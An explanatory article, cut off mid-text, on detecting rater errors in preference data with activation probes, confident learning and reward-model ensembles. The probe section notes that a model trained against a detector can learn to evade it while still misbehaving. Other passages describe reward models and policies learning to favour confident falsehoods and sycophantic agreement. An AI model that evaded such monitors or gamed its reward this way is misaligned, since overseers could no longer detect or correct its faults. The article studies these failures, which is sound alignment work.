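# Using Model Internals to Find Rater Errors in Preference Data

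## How preference data trains a model, and where internal signals can enter

Each item of preference data contains a prompt, two responses from a language model, and a label for the response a rater preferred. Developers train chat assistants on this data, mostly to instil qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tone or tact. The rater may be a hired worker or a member of the public, but is often another language model. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most of the popular datasets for one common training method now use labels from a leading AI model.

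Raters often disagree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among labellers at OpenAI. Random labelling would give 50%. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in taste, but some is rater error, meaning a label that the rater would reverse after reflecting with full information. Researchers have begun to look for such errors using the numbers a language model computes internally, which can carry information about a response that the rater missed.

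For example, a prompt might ask at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. Response A confidently gives the wrong answer, 100 °C, and claims that the boiling point is a fixed property of water. Response B gives roughly 70 °C, explains that the air pressure is low at the summit, and adds that the exact figure varies with the weather. The rater is in a hurry and picks A because it sounds certain.

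### From the rater's choice to a score

Developers collect many thousands of comparisons and fit a reward model to them. A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, which turns its final internal state into a single number, the score r. The standard way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

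Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and scores of 2 for A and 1 for B give 73%. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used these two scores to simulate raters who tend to prefer lies they haven't noticed over the truth.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels more probable. The penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gives to the recorded label. Suppose the rater wrongly chose A in the Everest question, while the reward model initially scores B at 2 and A at 1. The model then gives the rater's choice a probability of 27%, for a penalty of 1.31. Swapping the two scores would cut the penalty to 0.31, so training pushes A up and B down. The size of the push equals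 the probability the model gives to the opposite label, so a wrong label pushes hardest when the model favors the right answer. Here the push is 0.73 at the start and 0.27 once the scores have swapped.

One rating error among thousands does little harm. But if raters repeatedly favour confident wording, the reward model can learn to give answers higher scores for sounding confident, and it will then do the same on questions no rater has seen.

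The label also doesn't show whether the chosen response is correct. As Lambert points out, that response is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. Some raters mark how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a choice of one response over the other before training, which would remove any sign that a rater hesitated over the Everest answers.

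### Training the policy

The policy is the language model that developers are training to write responses. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the policy writes new responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the rest of the group. If the reward model has learned to give confident answers higher scores, an unqualified "100 °C" scores above more careful answers in its group, and the next batch contains more answers like it. The policy can also produce kinds of response that don't appear in the preference data, some of which earn high scores for bad reasons.

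Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips both the separate reward model and the fresh responses. It trains the policy on the fixed comparisons with this penalty:

−ln sigmoid(β × [change in ln-probability of the chosen response − change in ln-probability of the rejected response])

Both changes are relative to a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage of training, and β is a constant that the developers set. For the Everest comparison, DPO widens the gap in favour of A, but it need not make A more likely. Lambert describes runs in which both probabilities fall and the rejected response falls further, which may make responses that were neither chosen nor rejected in the data more likely. In the comparisons he reviews, DPO performs slightly worse than on-policy methods, but developers still use it widely because it is simple and needs less compute.

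Under DPO, a wrong label affects the policy directly. In on-policy learning, it affects the policy through the reward model, which learns from all the labels together and then scores text that nobody has checked.

To stop the policy from straying too far, developers subtract a penalty from its reward:

total reward = r(response) − β × KL(policy, reference)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Trainers estimate it by comparing the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to each of the policy's own responses. A response that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was under the reference model adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the estimate. A one-point gain in score easily outweighs the resulting penalty when β is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.23 points, but not when β is 1 and the penalty is 2.3 points. According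 to Wang and colleagues, the penalty preserves variety in the responses and keeps the policy among the kinds of text where the reward model is accurate. The β in the DPO formula has a similar role.

### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. These encode the model's internal state, but a human reader can't understand the raw numbers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

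The simplest tool for extracting information from activations is a linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay guide to the field, uses a toy network of three neurons as an example. Averaging its activations over many texts about cats might give [0.8, 0, 0.35]. That list defines a direction, and new activations that point the same way suggest that the text is about cats. Most probes learn the direction from labelled examples. A researcher building a probe for falsehood runs a model over statements already known to be true or false, records the activations at one layer, and fits a weight for each number so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Such a probe might give Everest response A a 90% chance of being false and response B a 10% chance.

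Probes need few labels because the model has already learned most of what they need. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a linear probe on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, the probe scored 0.805 with 100 training questions and only 0.834 with 1,000.

A probe finds a correlation, but it may be with something other than what the researcher meant to measure. If the false statements in the training set were also the blunt ones, the probe may detect bluntness instead of falsehood. A model may also represent one concept along several directions, only one of which the probe has learned. If the model has no information about boiling points at altitude, its activations can't help with the Everest question. Researchers can gather stronger evidence by altering the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether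 the model's behaviour changes to match.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list, made up almost entirely of zeros, from which it must be able to rebuild the original. Researchers hope that each entry in the longer list, called a feature, corresponds to one concept. They don't have to name the concepts in advance, so they can look through the features for patterns they had not thought to search for, which a probe does not allow. But according to Astral Codex Ten, different teams produced different features from the same model, and features that looked crisp turned out to be vague on closer inspection. Cundy and Gleave also found that, for flagging deceptive responses, detectors built on a sparse autoencoder generally did worse than probes on the raw activations.

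### How good is a detector?

A probe gives a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) shows what the choice can cost. It tested probes that detect mistakes in a model's calls to outside software. At a threshold that caught 90% of the mistakes, probes on models with 70 billion parameters also flagged about 34% of the correct calls on average, and on models of about 8 billion parameters the figure was 50% to 60%. Wrong labels are a different target, but the larger models' rates make a useful example. Applied to 10,000 comparisons of which 1,000 have wrong labels, they would give these counts:

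| | Label wrong | Label right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 3,060 | 3,960 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 5,940 | 6,040 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of correct labels that it flags by mistake, here 3,060 out of 9,000, or 34%. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, here 900 out of 3,960, or 23%. Reversing every flagged label would increase the number of wrong labels from 1,000 to 3,160.

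Precision depends on both the detector and how common errors are. If only 200 of the 10,000 labels were wrong, the same detector would have a precision of about 5%. A stricter threshold normally raises precision but leaves more errors undetected.

Thresholds can also become outdated when the underlying model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that routine updates shifted the false positive rate of probes that screen prompts, even though the probes ranked prompts about as well as before. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the rate back to within a few per cent of its target.

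### Reward, auditor or monitor

Suppose now that a probe does indicate that the 100 °C answer is false. Developers can put that information to work in three places.

Developers can use the probe's score as the reward. The policy writes answers about Everest, the probe scores each one, and training favours those it scores as true. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. They trained probes to imitate a larger model's verdicts, then rewarded the policy for retracting or correcting its own doubtful claims. The trained model was 58% less likely than the original to state falsehoods when probes also monitored its output and prompted corrections as it ran. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text, so the policy could not earn a false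 reward by changing its own activations, though it can still learn to write text that the probes misjudge.

A probe used as an auditor runs over the comparisons before training and never scores the policy. It flags a label when the rater chose an answer that looks false over one that looks true. Developers then drop the comparison, reverse it or send it to an expert. The probe must score both responses, because a false answer can be the right choice when the alternative is worse. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* audited the labels in the comparisons used to train OLMo 2 7B, an open model, with a probe for compliance with harmful requests rather than falsehood. Ai2 (2026), the institute that publishes the Olmo models, describes later work in which Goodfire traced a similar fault in Olmo 3 to individual comparisons. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) searches a preference dataset more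 broadly, for the concepts that separate chosen from rejected responses, so that people can decide which of them a model should learn.

Developers can instead keep the probe out of training and use it only to monitor the finished model. A high score on an Everest answer then raises an alert or blocks the reply. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has deployed probes in its Gemini models to catch misuse. Demand for such monitors is growing because capable models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) gives this as a reason for Anthropic to work on methods that inspect activations directly in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

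The argument for keeping a monitor separate from training is that a model trained against a detector can learn to evade it while still misbehaving, leaving the developer with a monitor that no longer detects the bad behaviour. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) notes that one commentator calls training against a detector "The Most Forbidden Technique".

A label audit falls between these positions. A probe used as the reward can score every response the policy writes, including answers to questions no rater ever saw. An audit can only correct existing comparisons and leaves the rest to the reward model or DPO, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of internal rewards it keeps. The probe should be harder to game in an audit because the policy never receives a score from it. But the errors the probe missed stay in the data, and the policy can learn any pattern they share,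 so it is also unclear how much of the risk auditing avoids.

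## What counts as a rater error

The Everest label is clearly a rater error, because the rater would reverse it after looking up the boiling point. A label is also an error if it breaks the instructions a hired rater was given. If the instructions put accuracy first and the rater picks the funnier answer over the more accurate one, the label is wrong even if the rater stands by it.

Plenty of doubtful labels would survive reflection and break no instructions, and reversing those would achieve nothing or do harm.

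### Disagreements, near-ties and bad pairs

Some raters disagree because they want different things. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for more things to do in San Diego. The chosen response suggests Legoland and the zoo, while the rejected one suggests shopping and craft beer. A parent and a beer lover could still disagree about these after careful reflection. The example isn't purely a matter of taste, though, because the chosen response repeats the zoo, which the assistant had already recommended.

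Developers who collect several votes on a comparison often keep only the majority's choice. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that DPO then treats a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote. Their method gives less weight to close votes and to raters who often depart from an inferred "true preference". Giving less weight to such raters makes sense when they are careless, but the method would probably also treat a rater with consistent but unusual tastes as unreliable.

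In a near-tie, the rater sees little difference between the responses. If the rater would choose one response today and the other tomorrow, neither label is much of an error. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between the same responses in pairs. Across 500 comparisons, the scores and the choices disagreed 58% of the time. This figure overstates the conflict because it includes pairs with equal scores where the rater still preferred one response. The pairs with conflicting verdicts were also closer in perceived quality than the rest.

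A rater may also have no opinion at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research showing that people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question a few months apart. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from preference data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters had leaned in one direction, so their answers did not cancel out.

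Other raters are consistent but understand the question differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Neither would reverse a label on reflection. Whether one of them has made an error depends on what the instructions meant by "helpful". If the instructions left that open, the developer should fix them instead of the labels.

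Finally, both responses may be bad. In one conversation that Yeh and colleagues reproduce, a user planning to rob a neighbour's house asks whether to go late at night, and both responses offer advice. The raters had no "both are bad" option, so they had to pick one. Reversing that label would teach the model to prefer the other response, which also gives advice on the robbery.

### A second look at 160 comparisons

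These examples come from HH, a public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic collected to make models helpful and harmless. Yeh and colleagues drew 80 comparisons at random from the helpful part and 80 from the harmless part. Three members of their lab, all familiar with the dataset, relabelled them. Each member judged whether the chosen response was better, the rejected one was better, both were good or both were bad, and the majority vote decided the new label.

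The team preferred the rejected response in 25% of the comparisons and judged both responses bad in another 25%. All three people gave different answers in fewer than 5%. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers then read the doubtful comparisons alongside the annotators' notes and sorted the problems into six sources. They counted how often each one occurred among the comparisons with low agreement and among those where both responses were bad:

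| Source of unreliability | Example | Low agreement | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake | The chosen response ignores the question | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question or missing context | What to see in San Diego | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | A quick answer or a clarifying question | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | Whether a weak answer is still good enough | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful advice in both responses | The burglary tips | 0% | 39% |
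| False or irrelevant content in both responses | Both miss the point of a joke | 4% | 36% |

Plain mistakes are rare in both columns, but that is weak evidence of how common they are overall. People tend to agree about obvious mistakes, so most should be among the comparisons where the team preferred the rejected response. Yeh and colleagues do not break that group down in the same way.

Their example of a plain mistake comes from a conversation about ideas for a date. The user says that board games are a great idea and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" In the chosen response, the assistant claims to be an expert on board games and offers to help invent a custom one. In the rejected response, it suggests dancing, a hike, cooking together or taking a class. The user might have meant other board games or other activities, but the chosen response suggests neither. A rater who reread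 the exchange would very likely reverse the label, however they understood the question.

The 25% figure measures how often a majority of three researchers disagreed with the original rater, not how often the rater made such a mistake. Some of those disagreements will be matters of taste, but the researchers may also have missed errors, such as a false claim that nobody thought to check. With only 160 comparisons, the figure also has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way.

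### Noise in other datasets

Estimates for other datasets vary with the method. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects earlier figures and puts the usual share of noisy labels at 20% to 40%, where a noisy label is one that disagrees with a reference such as expert judgement. For crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, the range was 19% to 37%.

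*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that disagree with a trained model's predictions. It flagged 39% of the items in HH and 48% in SHP, both of which have human labels, and between 1% and 6% in three other datasets. Nobody confirmed that the flagged labels were wrong. The paper also uses scores for single responses instead of comparisons, so the better of two bad responses could look mislabelled even though the rater chose correctly.

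The SHP figure is especially hard to take literally, because the dataset would be almost useless if 48% of its labels were random errors.

### Why random and systematic errors differ

Suppose that a share p of raters would prefer response A to response B with full information, and that each label is the wrong way round with probability e. A recorded label then favours A if the rater prefers A and makes no error, or prefers B and makes one. The recorded share q that favours A is:

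q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the majority's lead:

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

An error rate of e multiplies the more popular response's lead by 1 − 2e. As long as e is below one half, that factor is positive and the more popular response stays ahead. At an error rate of 48%, the factor is 0.04, so a true preference of 80% would show up as 51.2%.

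Suppose 80% of raters truly prefer A, but random errors, such as clicking the wrong button, flip 20% of the labels (e = 0.2). Then 68% of the labels favour A. The gap between the Bradley-Terry scores falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. Developers can make up for these errors with more data, although they need nearly four times as many labels to be equally sure which response leads.

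Suppose raters fall for confident falsehoods, as in the Everest comparison. With full information, 90% would prefer the careful, correct answer, but 70% of the labels in such comparisons are reversed. The recorded share in favour of the correct answer is then 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.34. The learned score gap is −0.66 when it should be +2.20, so the reward model ranks the falsehood higher. Collecting more data of the same kind only strengthens the evidence for the wrong order, because the share stays at about 34% whether there are 1,000 labels or a million.

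The average error rate can hide this. If comparisons like the Everest one make up 5% of a dataset and 10% of the other labels are wrong, the overall error rate is only 13%.

Systematic errors can also bias a reward model without changing which answer is preferred overall. Suppose raters make errors 30% of the time when the correct answer is cautious and never when it is confident. If the true preference for the correct answer is 90% in both cases, the recorded shares are 66% and 90%, so the correct answer still wins in both. The corresponding score gaps are 0.66 and 2.20. A reward model that adds up points for correctness and confidence can match both gaps by giving 1.43 points for being correct and 0.77 for sounding confident. It would then predict a 68% chance that the confident answer is preferred when two answers are equally accurate.

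### Evidence that raters make systematic errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how confident wording affects raters. They used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and crowd workers marked any errors they noticed. For comparison, the researchers checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the wording was assertive. This shows that the way a response sounds can make raters overlook falsehoods. The experiment doesn't give a rate of wrong labels, because the models are old now and the workers marked errors instead of choosing between responses.

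A separate group of crowd workers scored each response's overall quality from 1 to 5. These scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. This is weaker evidence, since good answers may also sound more assertive.

More recent work has focused on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that unlimited data does not remove such a bias. If the Bradley-Terry formula can describe the raters' choices exactly, the learned reward favours agreement on average whenever the raters do. The raters' average is taken over log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing response. This gives lopsided preferences more weight than mild ones, so an agreeing response could win most comparisons narrowly and still have the lower average reward if it loses a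 few badly.

They also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

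This doesn't prove that the raters were at fault, because a reward model can have biases that its raters lack. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did, but favoured agreement about as much as people did. Language models acting as judges, however, preferred the sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for humans. Many datasets now take their labels from an AI model, so this sort of bias can enter the labels, and replacing people with a model would not remove it.

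Other suspected causes have not yet been measured. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that length, confidence and emojis may sway votes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that changes in a rater's state during a session may distort labels. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may share the misconception in the prompt.

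### How much error training tolerates

Experiments that deliberately add errors have mostly added random ones. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed randomly chosen labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with up to 7 billion parameters. They describe performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were reversed, but with 30% reversed, the models kept only 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy. At the low end of that range, a reward model with a peak accuracy of 70% would fall to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

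The models' predicted probabilities also moved closer to 50% as the errors increased, as the formula implies. The largest loss was on HH, which may already have contained many errors. If a quarter of its labels were already random errors, reversing a random 30% of all the labels would multiply the majority's lead by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as an error rate of 40%.

Gao and colleagues looked at the trained policy instead. They treated one reward model's preferences as correct, used it to label responses, added errors to the labels and trained a small model on them with DPO. They measured how often the trained model's responses beat those of the original model. Below an error rate of 30%, each 10-point increase in errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still made the model slightly better at an error rate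 of 45%, but made it worse at 50%.

One study compared three kinds of error: random reversals of the rater's choice, choices that become less predictable when the responses are close in quality, and random mistakes in the scores behind the choices. All three did similar harm, and the authors conclude that the rate of error matters more than the type. But none of the three favours a particular feature, such as confident wording, so the conclusion doesn't extend to systematic errors.

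*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to real conditions. The researchers trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Another language model, the verifier, graded each answer against a list of criteria, and the grades served as the reward. The researchers compared the verifiers' grades with those of three frontier models, which also scored the trained models.

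A verifier's agreement with the frontier models only loosely predicted how well the trained policy scored. On the full set of medical questions, a policy trained with GPT oss 20B as verifier scored 0.37, while one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, even though GPT oss 20B agreed better with the frontier models. Gemma 4 26B did well in all three subjects. Policies trained with it scored on average only one percentage point below the best available alternative, and its grading cost 98.8% less than the frontier models'.

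Training the smallest policy with LFM2 24B as verifier, which had an agreement score of 0.54 out of 1, left the policy well below its starting point. The 8-billion-parameter policy also got worse when trained with an untrained copy of itself as verifier, although that verifier's agreement score was about 0.76. Verifiers with similar agreement can have very different effects, perhaps because they make different errors.

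These were real graders' mistakes, so some were probably systematic. However, Plesner and colleagues did not determine which mistakes mattered or run a dedicated test of whether the policies learned to exploit them. The frontier models might also share some biases with the verifiers and so miss the resulting faults. The experiment also concerns grades for new responses, not wrong labels in a fixed set of comparisons.

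Plesner and colleagues found in one experiment on programming tasks that wrong rewards at rates of up to 20% lowered performance by only about one point, but those errors were random. Plesner and colleagues also cite another group's finding that a Qwen model could improve at mathematics even with purely random rewards. Later researchers attributed this to a bias in the training algorithm and to contaminated data, which is a reason for caution about any claim that a model learns well from bad rewards.

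None of these experiments added errors tied to a feature of the responses in known, increasing numbers. Their reassuring results apply to random errors, so an audit would also achieve little by removing a modest number of those. An audit is more valuable if it finds recurring errors.

### When users vote against refusals

Visitors to public chatbot arenas type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. They dislike refusals. In Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 arena votes, cited in *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), refusing on ethical grounds cut a response's win rate from 36% to 8%.

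Kireyev found a similar reaction in users' behavior. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it, so he compared conversations that began with nearly identical risky prompts. In 7 of 13 samples, each covering one model on one set of conversations, a refusal made the user roughly 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six samples showed no clear effect.

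Whether a vote against a refusal is an error depends on what the model refused to do. If it declined a harmless request, the voter was right, and most developers would agree. If it declined to help with a burglary, the voter may have wanted the tips and may still want them after careful thought. In that case, the vote records a real preference that conflicts with the developer's aims. The voter also broke no instructions, because the arena only asked which answer they preferred. The same vote would be an error if it came from a hired rater whose instructions say to prefer refusals in such cases.

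A model can also refuse because it doesn't know the answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Someone who votes for a made-up answer believing it is true has clearly made a rater error, and would probably change their vote if they learned the facts.

Asking the voters to reconsider would help with false answers but might not settle the ethical cases. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that the way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in people's judgements of whether the response was ethically appropriate, while the user's intent explained almost none. People reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial help, so a voter who objects to a refusal may mainly object to how the model refused.

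A developer decides what its raters' instructions say, and so what counts as breaking them, but it can't decide what an arena visitor really prefers. It may still have good reasons to overrule a visitor's vote, for example when the visitor prefers a response that helps with burgling a neighbour, because the burglary would harm the neighbour. But a developer that reverses such votes is applying a policy, and it should count them separately from mistakes. Otherwise, the measured error rate would rise whenever the developer adopted a stricter policy on refusals, even if the raters were as careful as before.

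The distinction also limits what a probe can establish. If a probe for falsehood flags the answer a visitor voted for, that is some evidence the visitor was misinformed. A probe for compliance with harmful requests, like the one Goodfire used on OLMo's training data, can indicate that the preferred answer gave dangerous help, but not that the visitor would regret choosing it.

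## Flags from models trained on the labels: confident learning, reward-model disagreement and influence

Auditors can look for wrong labels without reading activations by training a model on the comparisons and checking which labels it still gives a low probability. If most raters preferred the accurate answer on similar questions, the trained model should give a low probability to the label that favours "100 °C". This takes little extra work, since many developers train a reward model anyway. The drawback is that the model learns what a good response looks like from the same labels the auditors want to check.

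### Confident learning

Cleanlab, the program that flagged 39% of the items in HH, uses a method called confident learning. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed it for data sorted into classes, such as photographs of animals. Preference data needs one change first. Datasets such as HH store the responses as "chosen" and "rejected", which leaves only one class. The auditor therefore shuffles the two responses in each pair and labels the item "first" or "second", depending on where the rater's choice ended up. The rest takes three steps:

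1. Divide the data into parts (Northcutt and colleagues used four). Train a model on all but one part and use it to predict the labels in the part left out. Repeat until every item has a probability from a model that never saw its label. A model that had trained on a wrong label might have memorised it.
2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the items labelled with it.
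3. Flag an item if its probability for the other class reaches the other class's threshold. If it reaches both thresholds, the more probable class counts.

Here is a small example with ten comparisons:

| Recorded label | Predicted probability of that label | Threshold (average) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90, 0.80, 0.85, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Second | 0.95, 0.75, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.70 |

The item labeled "first" at 0.15 has a probability of 0.85 for "second". That is above the 0.70 threshold, so the method flags it. The item labeled "second" at 0.40 has a probability of 0.60 for "first". That is below the 0.68 threshold, so the method doesn't flag it. Simple disagreement would flag both, because it flags every label with a probability below 50%.

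The method also estimates how many labels are wrong. Of the five items labelled "first", four reach the threshold for "first" and one reaches the threshold for "second", so the estimated error rate is one in five. Of the five labelled "second", three reach the threshold for "second" and two reach neither threshold. The method leaves those two out of the count, so it estimates no errors in this group. The estimate for the whole set is one wrong label in ten.

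Separate thresholds help when a model is more confident about one class than the other. If the order of the responses in each comparison is shuffled, position carries no information about which is better, so the two thresholds should be nearly equal with enough data. If both are 0.69, the method flags a label when its probability is 31% or less, which in a Bradley-Terry model means the chosen response scores at least 0.80 points below the rejected one. Confident learning on preference data is therefore close to simple disagreement with a stricter cut-off.

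Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds exactly the wrong labels if the errors in the predicted probabilities are not too large and the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class. The second condition is a fair approximation for photographs, where people mistake leopards for jaguars more often than for bathtubs. In shuffled comparisons, the true class is the position of the better response, so the condition means that every comparison has the same chance of a wrong label.

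Raters don't behave like that. They are more likely to choose the wrong answer about Everest when it sounds confident, and more likely to contradict themselves when two responses are close in quality. The proof therefore covers random errors, which training tolerates fairly well, but not systematic ones.

The method finds real mistakes in preference data. Mauck and Mueller (2023), in *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, ran their company's software on HH and found an example in which a user asked how to make a piñata and the rater chose a description of what a piñata is over instructions for making one. They gave a few good examples but no error rate, so we don't know how many of the other flags were right.

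A later, related method skips the training. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used an existing model to place similar texts near each other, and treated a label as suspect when the nearest texts had a different label. They flagged about 15% of the labels in data built from the harmless part of HH, but did not fully check the flags by hand.

They had also split each comparison into two conversations and given the label "harmless" to the one the rater preferred. One conversation they relabelled as harmful gives advice on drugging someone at a bar, but the rater may still have been right to prefer it to the alternative.

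### A test against human review

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, October 2026) reports a much more thorough check. It covers 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice, so its figures don't carry over directly to preference data. Seven students spent about two years checking every label against written criteria, and the project lead reviewed all the labels they rejected or doubted.

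In the test set of 40,000 pages, the reviewers found 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful. Larson and Leach then applied confident learning to the same pages, using eleven classifiers trained on a separate part of the dataset. The method estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, depending on the classifier.

Between 40% and 57% of the flagged pages had a wrong or doubtful label, far more than in a random sample. But the flags caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels. Simple disagreement caught 23.5% to 38.4%, with only slightly lower precision. The most accurate of the eleven classifiers found the smallest share of the bad labels.

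Larson and Leach attribute the misses to systematic labeling errors. The dataset's creators never defined the categories, so the original labels repeatedly put some kinds of pages in the wrong category. The reviewers rejected or doubted almost 31% of the labels on test pages marked "letter", and confident learning caught only an eighth of those. Across the full dataset, 84% of the "letter" pages that received a new label became memos. A classifier trained on thousands of memos marked "letter" learns to label such pages as letters.

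The clearest example is a placeholder page that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". It belongs in none of the categories, but most copies are labeled "advertisement". The test set contains 54 of these pages. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every one, including the 11 with a different label. For the other 43, the prediction matched the wrong label, so there was no disagreement to detect.

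Many of the bad labels were on pages that fit no category, while a preference comparison always has another response to choose. That difference doesn't seem to explain the result, because the method also found only 11% to 26% of the wrong labels that had a correct alternative. Duplicates may explain part of it, since about 35% of the test pages had a near-copy in the training data, which would make it easier for a classifier to reproduce a wrong label. A preference dataset with fewer near-copies might give better results, but only if its raters' errors were also less regular.

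### Disagreement among reward models

A single reward model may give a label a low probability by accident, for example because of the order in which it saw the data. Training several models and comparing their scores reduces that problem. For comparison i and reward model m, the reward gap is:

d(i, m) = r_m(chosen response) − r_m(rejected response)

With M models, the mean and the spread of the gap are:

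mean(i) = (1/M) × Σ d(i, m)

spread(i) = √[(1/M) × Σ (d(i, m) − mean(i))²]

Both sums run over the M models. A clearly negative mean suggests the label is wrong, and a mean near zero suggests a near-tie. A large spread means the result depends on random differences in training. Suppose four models give gaps of −2.1, −1.8, −2.4 and −1.7. The mean is −2.0 and the spread is only 0.27, so all four models clearly prefer the rejected response. Gaps of −6, 3, −5 and 0 have the same mean but a spread of 3.7, so that flag is much less reliable.

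Wang and colleagues used this approach on HH in 2024, with ten reward models trained on the same comparisons in different orders. The mean reward gap was negative for about 25% of the comparisons, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one comparison, a user asks how to study for a test efficiently, and the mean gap is −5.86. A single model with that gap would give the rater's choice a probability of 0.3%. In another, the user wants help with a running routine and both responses ask what kind. The mean gap is 0.003, as expected for a near-tie.

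The spread was harder to interpret. It was lowest for comparisons with gaps in the middle of the range and rose towards both ends, so the models disagreed most about the size of the gap when the gap was large. The study-tips comparison had a spread of 0.75, while the running comparison, a near-tie, had a spread of only 0.22. Judged by spread alone, the near-tie looks more reliable. Dividing the mean by the spread is more informative, giving about −8 for the study tips and almost zero for the running routine.

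Wang and colleagues checked the means by having GPT-4 label comparisons that the reward models had not trained on. GPT-4 agreed with the original rater in only 16% of the 500 comparisons with the lowest means, 54% of those with means near zero, and 96% of the 500 with the highest means. This is good evidence that the mean carries information about the labels, but weaker evidence about rater errors, because GPT-4 is an old model by now and may share some of the raters' biases.

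All ten models learned from the same raters, so adding more like them doesn't add independent evidence. A small spread shows that the result is stable, but all ten can still be wrong.

### Weighting each label during training

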